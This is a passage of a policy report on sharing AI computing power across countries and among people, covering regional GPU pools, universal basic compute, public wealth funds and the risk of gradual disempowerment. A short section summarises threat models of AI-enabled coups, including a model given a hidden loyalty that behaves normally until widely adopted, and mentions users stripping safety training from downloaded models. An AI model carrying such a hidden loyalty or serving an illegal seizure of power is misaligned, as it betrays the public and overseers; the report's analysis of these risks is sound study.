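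Cassava recently opened a site with 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town. If they were as fast as H100s, they would make up one eight-thousandth of the world's AI compute. Chislett says this isn't enough for Africa. His company sells data-centre services and would profit from expansion, but the figures support his claim. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa, complains that the continent has cables, computers and policies but no single arrangement to connect them. Regional pools could help connect them.

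The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. The country's export-finance office supports Emirati companies that sell abroad, sometimes by lending to the governments that buy from them. A year later the office said it had received inquiries worth over $1 billion and was deploying just over a tenth of the money. The initiative also covers health care, education and farming, so only part of it will go to computing power.

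Export finance can get a project started faster than a UN fund that has no donors. But a government that borrows to buy Emirati equipment gives up its choice of supplier, and it may still be repaying the loan when the chips are out of date. An official who wants the best data centre for the money should compare the loan with any other offers.

Smaller efforts focus on research and training. Canada announced $10 million in 2025 to develop an "equal compute network" with Britain's foreign ministry. At the assumed cost per chip, that would pay for about 160 GPUs. The UN supports a network for building AI skills that now has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These centres could become the first users of regional pools, since they bring together people who would know how to use the chips.

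### Skills and electricity before chips

Some African officials think other needs should come before GPUs. Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre heads the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which governments assess one another. At the conference ITWeb covered, she said that 57 percent of Africa's schools have no computers and that no country has leapt ahead in technology without getting the fundamentals right.

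A country may not need a large data centre to run a useful AI system. Shadab Khan of Adia Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, described a model that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. He said that in a two-year trial alongside normal practice, it reduced radiologists' workload by 80 percent without missing any scans that showed the disease. The model can run inside a hospital on hardware that costs as little as $200, so the assumed price of one GPU in a regional pool would pay for about 300 such machines. Khan presented these results himself, and training the model still required a bigger computer. But a health ministry with a small budget might reasonably buy the $200 machines before anything else.

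Funding for chips also doesn't supply the people and data that local AI requires. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report in which leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6 percent in English but above 60 percent in Yoruba. Faster chips won't fix that unless somebody collects recordings of Yoruba speakers. Badr Jafar, an Emirati envoy for business and philanthropy, said that "an AI model can cross a border in seconds," while skills and institutions take years to build. He wants donors to pay for data such as these recordings and for the staff who keep a system working after a trial ends.

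Governments also need people who can judge what they are buying. At a United Nations (2026) session, a speaker for the UN Development Programme distinguished between a lack of access to compute and a lack of institutions that can adopt AI safely. Ordinary government purchases are already bringing AI into countries faster than officials can keep up. According to Guterres's 2025 report, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

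The argument against waiting is that the gap widens by itself. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former telecommunications regulator in Mexico, told Steibel's session that investment flows to places that already have computing power, so the others fall further behind. Engineers who can't practise at home may also emigrate. Demand can also bring in data centres before everything else is ready. Nigeria has ordered companies to store regulated payment data in the country by January 2027, and the African Export-Import Bank says this has led to hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. But those centres will mainly store data, and a GPU cluster needs much more electricity.

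A fund could pay for cloud time and training straight away, and deliver chips in batches once a site has reliable power and enough staff to run them. This would be slower than a ministry might like, but fewer expensive chips would sit idle.

### Spreading compute and limiting it

When governments spread chips more widely, more people can train or run dangerous AI. China's public position is that fear of this does more harm than good. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers for a Beijing-based organisation, describes export controls as part of a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation on safety. It argues that the controls haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading.

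At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different argument for spreading AI. He said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", yet wanted it to spread faster in the global South, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Microsoft sells cloud services in those countries. Both statements can be right if the AI that spreads is mostly for uses like tuberculosis screening, but general-purpose chips can also be used for many other things.

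The danger a pool creates depends on its size and the type of risk. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for general models in the revoked 2023 US executive order, so a pool of that size would be too slow to compete with frontier developers. But the same chips would pass the order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, in about 35 hours. They could also run dozens of copies of a frontier model that someone had stolen or downloaded. If the fund put all 48,000 chips it might acquire in one place, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 60 days. If the chips were divided equally among five regions, each site would need about 300 days. Regional pools are therefore safer than one global pool in this respect, but there would be more sites to guard.

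Supervised remote access could reconcile some of these aims. The chips stay in a guarded data centre, and users in other countries send their work over the internet. The operator checks who they are, limits how much computing each project receives, and keeps records. For example, a project limited to 100 H100s for two weeks could perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the biological threshold. Most university projects would fit within this limit. Anyone who wanted more would have to explain the work to a panel of experts, which might approve a weather model but scrutinise a model trained on virus data more closely.

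This would make large training runs difficult to hide. If someone opened several accounts at one pool, its operator would have the evidence from all of them, but would not see work sent to other clouds. Misuse that needs little computing time would be harder to detect. For example, a user could remove the safety training from a downloaded model or ask it for help with a cyberattack. To detect this, the operator would have to look at what users were computing, and a hospital might then be right to refuse to send its patients' records.

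Supervision also leaves users dependent on whoever supervises them. Exporters like remote access partly because they can withdraw it, but that is a risk for governments that rely on it. The United States could order its cloud companies to cut off a country for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a vote at the UN.

McNeil applies a similar criticism to the UN's own plans. He argues that the Global Fund could deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce if it accepts donated compute, models and training from the dominant technology companies. For example, a company could donate $20 million in cloud credits, and a tax authority could build its systems around that company's software. When the credits ran out, moving elsewhere would take years, so the government would start paying the full price.

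He is right about the risk, but a poor country that refused all such gifts might go without computing power. The fund could ask companies for cash, or accept credits only if recipients could move their software to another provider, but neither rule would end the dependence on Nvidia.

A regional pool controlled by its members seems a better place to supervise users than an American company's cloud. The members could allow the operator to suspend a user only on listed grounds, such as a suspected attack, and require it to explain each suspension to them. Each country could also keep enough chips at home to run services that must never stop. It would still depend on others for large jobs and new chips, but no single supplier could suddenly cut off its hospitals' computing. This would cost more than cloud credits, and it would reassure exporters only if they trusted the members to supervise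 one another's researchers.

### Access as a reason to join

Sharing could also help bring states into an international agreement on AI. Certification under Belfield's scheme would let a country buy chips, which is worth little to a government that can't afford them. If certified countries also received time on a shared pool of computing power, even those governments would gain something from the agreement.

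The Global Fund's practice of paying for results would suit such a bargain. Donors could pay for identity checks on users and reports of serious incidents, and could also fund the regulator's staff. Certificates would then more often be based on a working regulator than on a copied law.

But the offer appeals most to countries that are least likely to train a dangerous frontier model. For a country with no GPUs, access to 225 would be a gain. It would not matter to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which can buy chips by the tens of thousands, or to the United States or China. Governments that might break the limits would need a different reason to accept them.

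Small countries also matter to the agreement because smugglers can send chips through a country that has no AI developers. A government would have more reason to stop them if it could lose its place in a pool. Broad membership would also make the agreement look less like a cartel of chip producers. However, poor countries could fairly object if they had to accept inspectors in exchange for a few hundred GPUs while the United States, with most of the world's AI compute, accepted no inspectors.

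## Sharing computing power among people

A country that gets chips through a regional pool still has to decide who inside it may use them. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the All-In podcast that the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of universal basic income, a regular cash payment with few or no conditions. Each person would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to TechSpot.

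Altman argued that the right to use a very capable model could become more valuable than money. "You own like part of the productivity," he said in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. If AI did more and more of the world's work, a fixed fraction of its computing power would probably gain value, while a fixed payment would stay the same. He didn't explain who would pay for the chips or how large each person's share would be.

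He has since broadened the idea. In an interview on 30 April 2026, he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes his new preference for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". People who own compute can use it immediately to run a model, while those who own equities (company shares) have to wait for a dividend or find a buyer.

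### What an equal share would amount to

AI models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (The active parameters are the weights that a model uses for a given token, and many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time.) If everyone in the world had an equal share of all AI chips, each person would get:

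tokens per second per person = (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × number of people)

As an illustration, take 20 million chips as fast as an H100, 30 percent utilisation, a model with 50 billion active parameters, and 8.2 billion people.

(20 million × 10^15 × 0.3) / (2 × 50 billion × 8.2 billion) ≈ 7 tokens per second

With Epoch AI's figure of about 16 million chips for the end of 2025, the answer is just under 6. If the stock has again grown 2.6 times in a year, the answer would now be about 15.

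Six tokens per second is roughly as fast as people read. That adds up to about 500,000 tokens a day, or several novels, so anyone who asks a chatbot a few simple questions would have plenty to spare. But many models now generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A question that took 20,000 tokens would use almost an hour of a person's share, and a programming job that took 10 million would use about 20 days.

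The formula is too generous. It assumes every chip is used to answer people, with none left for training new models or choosing advertisements. It counts the tokens a model writes but not the documents it reads first. It also ignores the limits that a chip's memory sets. People want answers at similar times of day, so many shares would sit idle at night. People without an internet connection couldn't use a share at all.

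The answer also depends on who counts as "everybody". Altman was talking about one company's model, but even 4 million chips, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined at the end of 2025, would give each person in the world only about 1.5 tokens per second. If the same chips served only the 340 million people in the United States, each person would get about 35 tokens per second.

Each person's share of global computing power would be worth little money. With 16 million chips, about 510 people would share each one, and each person's part would have cost about $60 at 2025 prices. It would provide 17 hours of GPU time a year, worth $34 if an hour rents for $2. That would help someone living on a few dollars a day but couldn't replace a wage.

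### Four ways to divide the same chips

Equal shares are one possible rule. Suppose a data centre has 8,000 GPU-hours to allot this month and four users want them. A student needs 500 hours to adapt a translation model for her thesis, and a hospital needs 3,000 to work through a backlog of scans. A start-up wants 6,000 to train its first product. A trading firm would use all 8,000 to improve its forecasts of share prices. The table shows what each would get under four rules. In the last column, the government favours new AI companies first and hospitals second.

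| User | Hours wanted | Most it would pay per hour | Equal shares | Market price | Need | Public priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 500 | $0.20 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Hospital | 3,000 | $2 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Start-up | 6,000 | $3 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Trading firm | 8,000 | $5 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Equal sharing doesn't require anyone to judge whose use matters most, but it gives the student four times the computing power she can use while the hospital leaves a third of its scans unread. Under market pricing, the trading firm outbids everyone. A high bid doesn't always mean a valuable use, because bids also depend on how much money the bidder has. The firm's better forecasts may mostly take profits from other traders, while the hospital's bid reflects its budget more than what a diagnosis is worth to a patient. Unlike the other rules, however,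 market pricing earns the owner money to buy more chips.

Allocating computing power by need puts the hospital and the student first, but someone has to decide what counts as need, and applicants will exaggerate. A hospital that needs 3,000 hours and expects officials to cut its request by a third will ask for 4,500. Giving priority to public goals lets an elected government support things no single user would pay for, such as a domestic AI industry, but it also gives start-ups a reason to lobby ministers.

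Allowing resale tends to keep the income from computing power equally divided, but not its use. If the trading firm offers $4 an hour, the other three users can each sell their 2,000 hours for $8,000. The firm then runs every chip, as it would under market pricing, but three quarters of the payment for the chips goes to the other users instead of the data centre's owner.

Selling shares doesn't have to undo the sharing completely. The student can keep the 500 hours she needs and sell the rest for $6,000. The hospital could never have found $8,000 to outbid the firm, but it already owns its hours and can refuse to sell them. But under Altman's version, only people would receive shares, so the hospital would own no hours. To read all its scans, it would need about 175 people to each donate a full year's share.

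Small shares are useful for answering questions, but training a model requires combining many of them. The 20,000-chip cluster in this report's first example would need the shares of about 10 million people. A city of a million people could assemble nearly 2,000 chips, enough for a good deal of research, if its residents agreed to pool their shares.

People who pooled their computing power would face the problems of any shared resource. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries. Those that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of an offence. In a city's compute pool, a member who secretly resold hours meant for medical research might lose a month's access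 the first time and be expelled after a third offence. Villagers who shared water could often see who was taking too much, but members of a compute pool would need usage records, which might expose what their neighbours were asking AI systems.

### How public programmes choose users

Governments already give away or subsidise some computing power, though none gives every citizen a share. Their programmes combine the rules in the table.

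The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States awards computing time like a research grant. Researchers and teachers at American institutions describe their projects in a short application, and reviewers decide who gets time. The National Science Foundation started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, using government supercomputers and cloud time donated by technology companies. The pilot had supported several hundred projects by late 2025. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot began with far less.

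Europe gives small companies more attention. The European Union's AI Factories are public supercomputing centres with staff who help users adapt their software. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 of them. Start-ups and other small firms can use the machines free for innovation projects, and researchers can apply too. Requests for up to 50,000 GPU-hours go through a quick procedure, and larger ones get a fuller review. If the world's chips were divided equally among people, 2,900 people would together get about 50,000 GPU-hours in a year.

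India subsidises the price of computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. Private cloud companies offer GPUs through a government portal, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. By late 2025 the portal listed about 38,000 GPUs at an average of roughly 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar. That is about one GPU for every 38,000 Indians, and many of the chips are less powerful than an Nvidia H100.

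The Indian programme also shows how far public priority can depart from equal shares. The government gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for about six months to build a model for Indian languages. If the world's chips were divided equally, about a million people would together receive that much computing in a year. The award may still have been the better choice, since a million people with 17 hours each on an H100 could not have trained the model separately, and many more than a million could use the finished model.

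These figures show more about what the programmes offer than about how well people use it. A portal can list thousands of chips that sit idle because applicants lack data or because their projects need a different kind of chip. Users of NAIRR and Europe's supercomputers have little say over the rules, so by Ostrom's standard these programmes look more like public services than a commons, although Garrido-Merchán counts them as computing power held in common.

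### Cash, company shares and public funds

Most people don't run a laboratory or a start-up, so a share of AI's profits might serve them better than time on AI chips. The main alternatives expose them to different risks.

| Arrangement | What a person receives | What happens if AI companies do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Payments continue if lawmakers can find other taxes |
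| Public wealth fund | A yearly payment, or public services | Payments shrink unless the fund owns other things too |
| Personal shareholding | Company shares and any dividends | The shares lose value |
| Windfall Clause | Whatever a company's promised donations pay for | The company owes nothing |
| Compute share | Chip time to use, sell or donate | Chip time gets cheaper, or stops if the issuer fails |

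In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare choices like these with the old argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. They rank the proposals by how much control people get over the capital that produces the income, which may also affect how much political influence they keep. Cash gives the least control, public funds give more, and personal shareholdings give more still.

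Cash has the best evidence behind it, while nobody has run even a small trial of universal basic compute. Weeks describes a trial in Stockton, California, in which 125 residents received $500 a month for two years. In the first year, full-time employment rose more than twice as fast among them as in a comparison group. In a larger study, which Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less per week and spent more on health care and education. Their well-being rose at first, but the gain had faded by the second year. These trials can't show what would happen if a whole country received payments while jobs disappeared.

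#### OpenAI's 5 percent and Sanders's 50 percent

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). Tech Policy Press calls the mechanisms vague. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Lichtenberg quotes, dismisses the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

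By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a stake in the company, and wanted other AI developers to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares might go into Trump accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children. In The Algorithm, *MIT Technology Review*'s newsletter on AI, James O'Donnell calculated that a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, or roughly $320 for each of about 133 million American households.

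That is the value of the shares, not a yearly income. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, a household would receive $16 a year. The payments would matter to most families only if OpenAI became many times more valuable or many other companies joined. O'Donnell concludes that such plans currently work more as a story than as a policy.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the biggest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports. Firms with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business so that the public got a stake in that part. Sanders estimates that the fund would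 be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

The payment depends on share prices staying high. Most of these companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money, and large sales could push prices down. Sanders says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if valuations fell. But the fund would own half of the companies, so if they lost half their value, the yearly payment would drop to about $500.

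Such a fall is quite possible. Leaked accounts cited in Mukunda's *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at about $21 billion, on revenue of about $13 billion. Prospect points to circular deals in which Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips, making it hard to tell how much of the boom is real. A fund that also owned shares in banks, farms and shops would be safer, but it would gain less if AI companies took over much of the economy.

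Mukunda's main worry is that a government with shares in OpenAI would be regulating a company it partly owns. If officials delayed a dangerous model, the public's shares might lose value just before an election. He thinks a 50 percent stake would be even worse. Governments already have some interest in the companies' success because they collect taxes from them, but voters can't check tax revenue every day as they can a share price.

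Norway reduces this problem by keeping its $2 trillion fund's stake in each company small. Weeks reports that the fund owns about 1.5 percent of every listed company, under a mandate from parliament, and publishes its holdings. Sanders couldn't easily copy that arrangement, because he wants the fund to control the companies as well as share in their profits. A seven-member commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports both aims but rejects his way of pursuing them. The aims can also conflict, because if the commission slowed AI down to protect the public, it might reduce every American's payment.

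#### Gifts and promises from companies

Some companies have begun to give shares away before any law requires it. On 18 October Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. It may add another 2 percent each time its value rises by half above a baseline it has not yet disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company says it might use the money for large donations or "direct distributions to specific populations", as Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports. However, nobody outside the company has a right to a payment. Anthropic will own the fund, its board will decide on the additions, and it has not yet explained how it will govern the fund.

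Elon Musk said the next day that he would give every American child one share of SpaceX, which owns xAI. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) values this gift at $10.5 billion, or $146 per child, and Anthropic's 5 percent at $75 billion or more. He calculates that the two gifts together equal only about two days of American wages and benefits. He is still enthusiastic about them because people tend to spend their pay, but shares they hold can grow in value.

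He also points to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and now holds about $92 billion. Anthropic's gift is nearly as large, but Alaska has only about 740,000 residents, so its fund holds roughly $124,000 for each. Divided among everyone in the United States, the same amount would be about $270 per person.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI developer would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. Companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will have to pay. Signing costs little in advance because most companies will never earn that much.

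Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the clause takes 20 percent of a company's profit above 1 percent of that, or $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe 20 percent of the $800 billion above the threshold. That is $160 billion, or just under $20 for each person in the world. No company earns close to $2 trillion today, so the clause would do nothing for people who lose their jobs before one does. A company that rich might also be powerful enough to ignore the contract or move its profits to a firm that never signed it. Unlike Sanders's fund, though, the clause could benefit people in every country.

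### Ageing chips, quick sales and the issuer's control

Diamandis compares compute to the land that the US government gave settlers under the Homestead Act of 1862. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, and families could farm the same fields for generations. Chips, by contrast, soon go out of date, and computing time can't be stored. A farmer who has no use for a model in January can't save that month's chip time for the harvest, but she could save a cash payment.

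How much an allocation of computing power loses as it ages depends on what the issuer promised. Suppose each person gets a fixed number of FLOP a year, set at an equal share of what the world's chips can perform at the start. If the total stock grows 2.6 times a year, that amount will be 38 percent of an equal share after one year and 15 percent after two. Its resale price will probably fall too, though it could become more useful to its owner because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If the issuer instead promised a fixed *fraction* of the world's chips, each person's share would stay the same as the stock grew, but somebody would have to keep paying for new chips.

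A second objection is that most people would sell their compute. For many this would be sensible, since a person who needs $34 for food gains nothing from being told to run a language model, and Weeks points out that nobody can pay the rent with compute. But if nearly everyone sells, universal basic compute becomes a small cash payment that rises and falls with the price of chips. Giving people cash directly would be simpler and would not require a market in which billions of people each sell a few hours of computing time.

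Trammell and Ho give reasons why a government might restrict sales anyway. People may underestimate how much they will need the asset later, and widespread ownership may benefit everyone by keeping capital out of a few hands. Ownership can concentrate quickly. After Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and investors who bought them up gained control of large businesses. Musk's SpaceX gift restricts sales for this or a similar reason. According to Diamandis, children cannot sell for five years or until the end of the year they turn 17, whichever comes first.

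It would make sense to let people sell a month's chip time but not the right to receive it in future. A family could then sell its December hours to pay the heating bill and still get more in January. Lenders might get round the ban by advancing money against future hours, so the law would have to limit such loans too. These rules would prevent people from permanently losing their share, though they wouldn't make the hours worth much.

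Even people who kept their shares might control very little. Under Altman's original idea, OpenAI would presumably run both the chips and the model. It could suspend accounts, forbid certain uses, or supply the promised number of tokens from a cheaper, weaker model. Weeks says that receiving public money differs from depending on such a service by "the difference between being a citizen and being a customer".

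The issuer would also have to stop people from claiming two shares. TechSpot expects a privacy dispute like the one over Worldcoin, another of Altman's projects, which scans people's irises to tell them apart. Spain, France and Portugal temporarily banned it, and Kenya ordered it to stop. An issuer could check ordinary identity documents instead, but that would exclude people without them, many of whom are poor.

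Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The issuer could promise GPU-hours instead of tokens, and let people run any lawful model on them, including one they had downloaded. People could have the right to move their hours to another data centre, so a company that treated them badly would lose their business. This would work only if several independent suppliers took part, and each would want to be paid. A government could pay them and set the terms, but officials could then decide whose access to cut.

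## Why people may lose their hold over governments and companies

Anyone who lives on a share of computing power or a yearly payment depends on the provider to keep providing it. Governments and employers have mostly had to listen to people like this because they depended on them in return. Several researchers fear that advanced AI will end that mutual dependence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and companies have needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices.
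2. People could refuse to do these things, and this gave them leverage.
3. Advanced AI could do most of this work instead.
4. Rights that rest on leverage will therefore weaken unless something else supports them.

### How being needed gave people power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, find that throughout the history of modern states, people have had leverage over governments that needed their work and cooperation. A government that wanted productive workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders. Workers have similar leverage over companies, though the stakes are usually smaller. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), give the example of Silicon Valley firms that did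 their programmers' laundry because the programmers could easily leave for a competitor.

Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold something. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, but ruled them by force. Wiens, Poast and Clark make this point about taxes in *The Political Resource Curse*. A ruler has to bargain with citizens who can move their businesses abroad or hide them, and democratic institutions assure those citizens that he will keep his side of the bargain.

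Some people also do fairly well without their work being needed. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly, which is good evidence against the fourth step. However, pensioners have votes, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire one day. Pensions may partly depend on the bargaining power of people who still work, and nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone works.

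### Whether AI can replace most workers

The third step is a forecast, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, despite electrification and computers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. For example, a calculator does arithmetic but a person has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may be able to do both.

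Economists who expect human work to keep its value can appeal to comparative advantage. Even if AI did every job better than people, computing power would be limited, so its owners would use it where it earned the most and leave the remaining work to people.

People's wages would depend on the price of compute. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and does the work a bookkeeper does in ten hours. No company would then pay the bookkeeper more than 20 cents an hour for the same work. If more valuable uses, such as designing medicines, raised the chip's price to $400 an hour, the bookkeeper could earn up to $40 an hour. People could therefore earn a living wage as long as compute stayed scarce enough. But chipmakers are adding to the supply quickly, and better algorithms let each chip do more. Comparative advantage guarantees people some work, but that work may not pay a living wage.

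Customers may also insist on humans for some jobs. For example, most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the problem is who would pay the teacher. Suppose a school place costs a government $120,000 over twelve years, and the graduate later pays an extra $200,000 in tax. The government gains $80,000. If AI takes the graduate's job, the government loses the $120,000, however much parents like the teacher. It might still fund the school because voters want it or because education is good in itself, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

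### Coups, competition and neglect

Coups have always needed soldiers to seize the ministries and officials to take orders from the new rulers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of these people. A president could demand military AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Somebody inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally until long after ministries and armies had adopted it. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover against opponents who had only weaker ones.

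If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of warning someone, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 people, it is 82 percent. Real plotters choose their accomplices and influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a small conspiracy is much easier to keep secret.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over governments and companies without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one whose AI makes decisions faster. The faster company can then spend some of its profits lobbying for lighter rules on AI, which makes it harder for other companies to keep human managers. Defence ministries face similar pressure if they believe a rival state is handing decisions to machines. Everyone involved might regret the result. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what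 its owner wanted, so better technical safety wouldn't prevent it.

People might not notice for a long time that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

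The "intelligence curse" could also happen without a plot. Drago and Laine ask what people in power would choose to pay for once their income came from AI. The school in the example would lose its funding even if no one seized power and no competitor forced the government to cut it. If Drago and Laine are right, a government could still neglect its citizens even if laws made coups impossible.

Most of this has not happened. Governments already use AI for surveillance, employers use it in hiring, and lawyers use it to draft contracts. Companies and officials have handed some decisions to AI, but states still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In 2022, taxes on companies of all kinds made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching this number. They would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived if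 governments began to depend on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides about 75 percent of its revenue.

### What oil did to governments

No state depends on AI for its income yet, so *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, draws on the example of "rentier states", which get most of their income from a natural resource instead of from taxing their citizens. Such a government can neglect its people and still fund itself, though it doesn't always do so. The paper cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263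 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's did. This suggests that the threat of rebellion can protect people even when the state doesn't need their taxes. But the threat would offer little protection if AI also made rebellion hopeless. A government with good enough surveillance could find the organisers before a protest began, and it could use autonomous drones to attack a crowd when soldiers might refuse.

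Two countries can't establish a general rule, and political scientists have argued for years about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at how each country changed over time instead of only comparing oil states with others. This matters because a country may have had both oil and dictators for unrelated historical reasons. They found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Their 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

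In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it moved to democracy more than twice as often as countries with it. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant production from $100 to $500 of oil per person a year, the difference grew to five times as often.

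If this is right, the effect depends on whether the government gets the money. AI companies today keep most of what they earn, much as oil companies did in the 1950s. A government would become a rentier only if it taxed them heavily or owned large parts of them. This is a problem for proposals to protect people from AI with a public wealth fund, because the fund would also give the state an income that didn't depend on its citizens' work. Much would depend on whether citizens had a legal right to the payments.

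Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries and found good evidence that resource income keeps autocracies in place, but none that it brings democracies down. The effects on democracies were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Suppose an autocracy as dependent on oil as Saudi Arabia has a 5 percent chance of being a democracy in a given year. According to their model, a permanent rise in resource income from 35 to 38.5 percent of the economy would reduce the chance ten years later to a little over 2 percent. In a country like Egypt, with much less oil, a rise in resource income from 5 to 5.5 percent of the economy would reduce the chance from 5 percent to 4.3 percent.

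The finding about democracies is less reassuring than it looks, because every country in the study's most dependent group was an autocracy. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence on what happens to a democracy that gets most of its income from one source, which is the situation Drago and Laine worry about.

A smaller study also suggests that strong institutions help. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries without the same oil shock. On average, the oil countries ended up 8 percent less democratic than their comparison mixes. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Drago and Laine cite this study for the effects of discovering oil, but its main test begins when the rate of discovery peaks and starts to decline.

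*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was too large to ignore but varied considerably by region and institutions. There seems to be fairly strong evidence that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power, at least since about 1980, but weak evidence that it destroys established democracies.

### Norway, the hard case

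Norway is a counterexample to the resource curse, since its oil wealth has benefited nearly everyone and it remains a stable democracy. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns against treating it as a model. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts and little corruption. Citizens could see from the start what their government did with the money.

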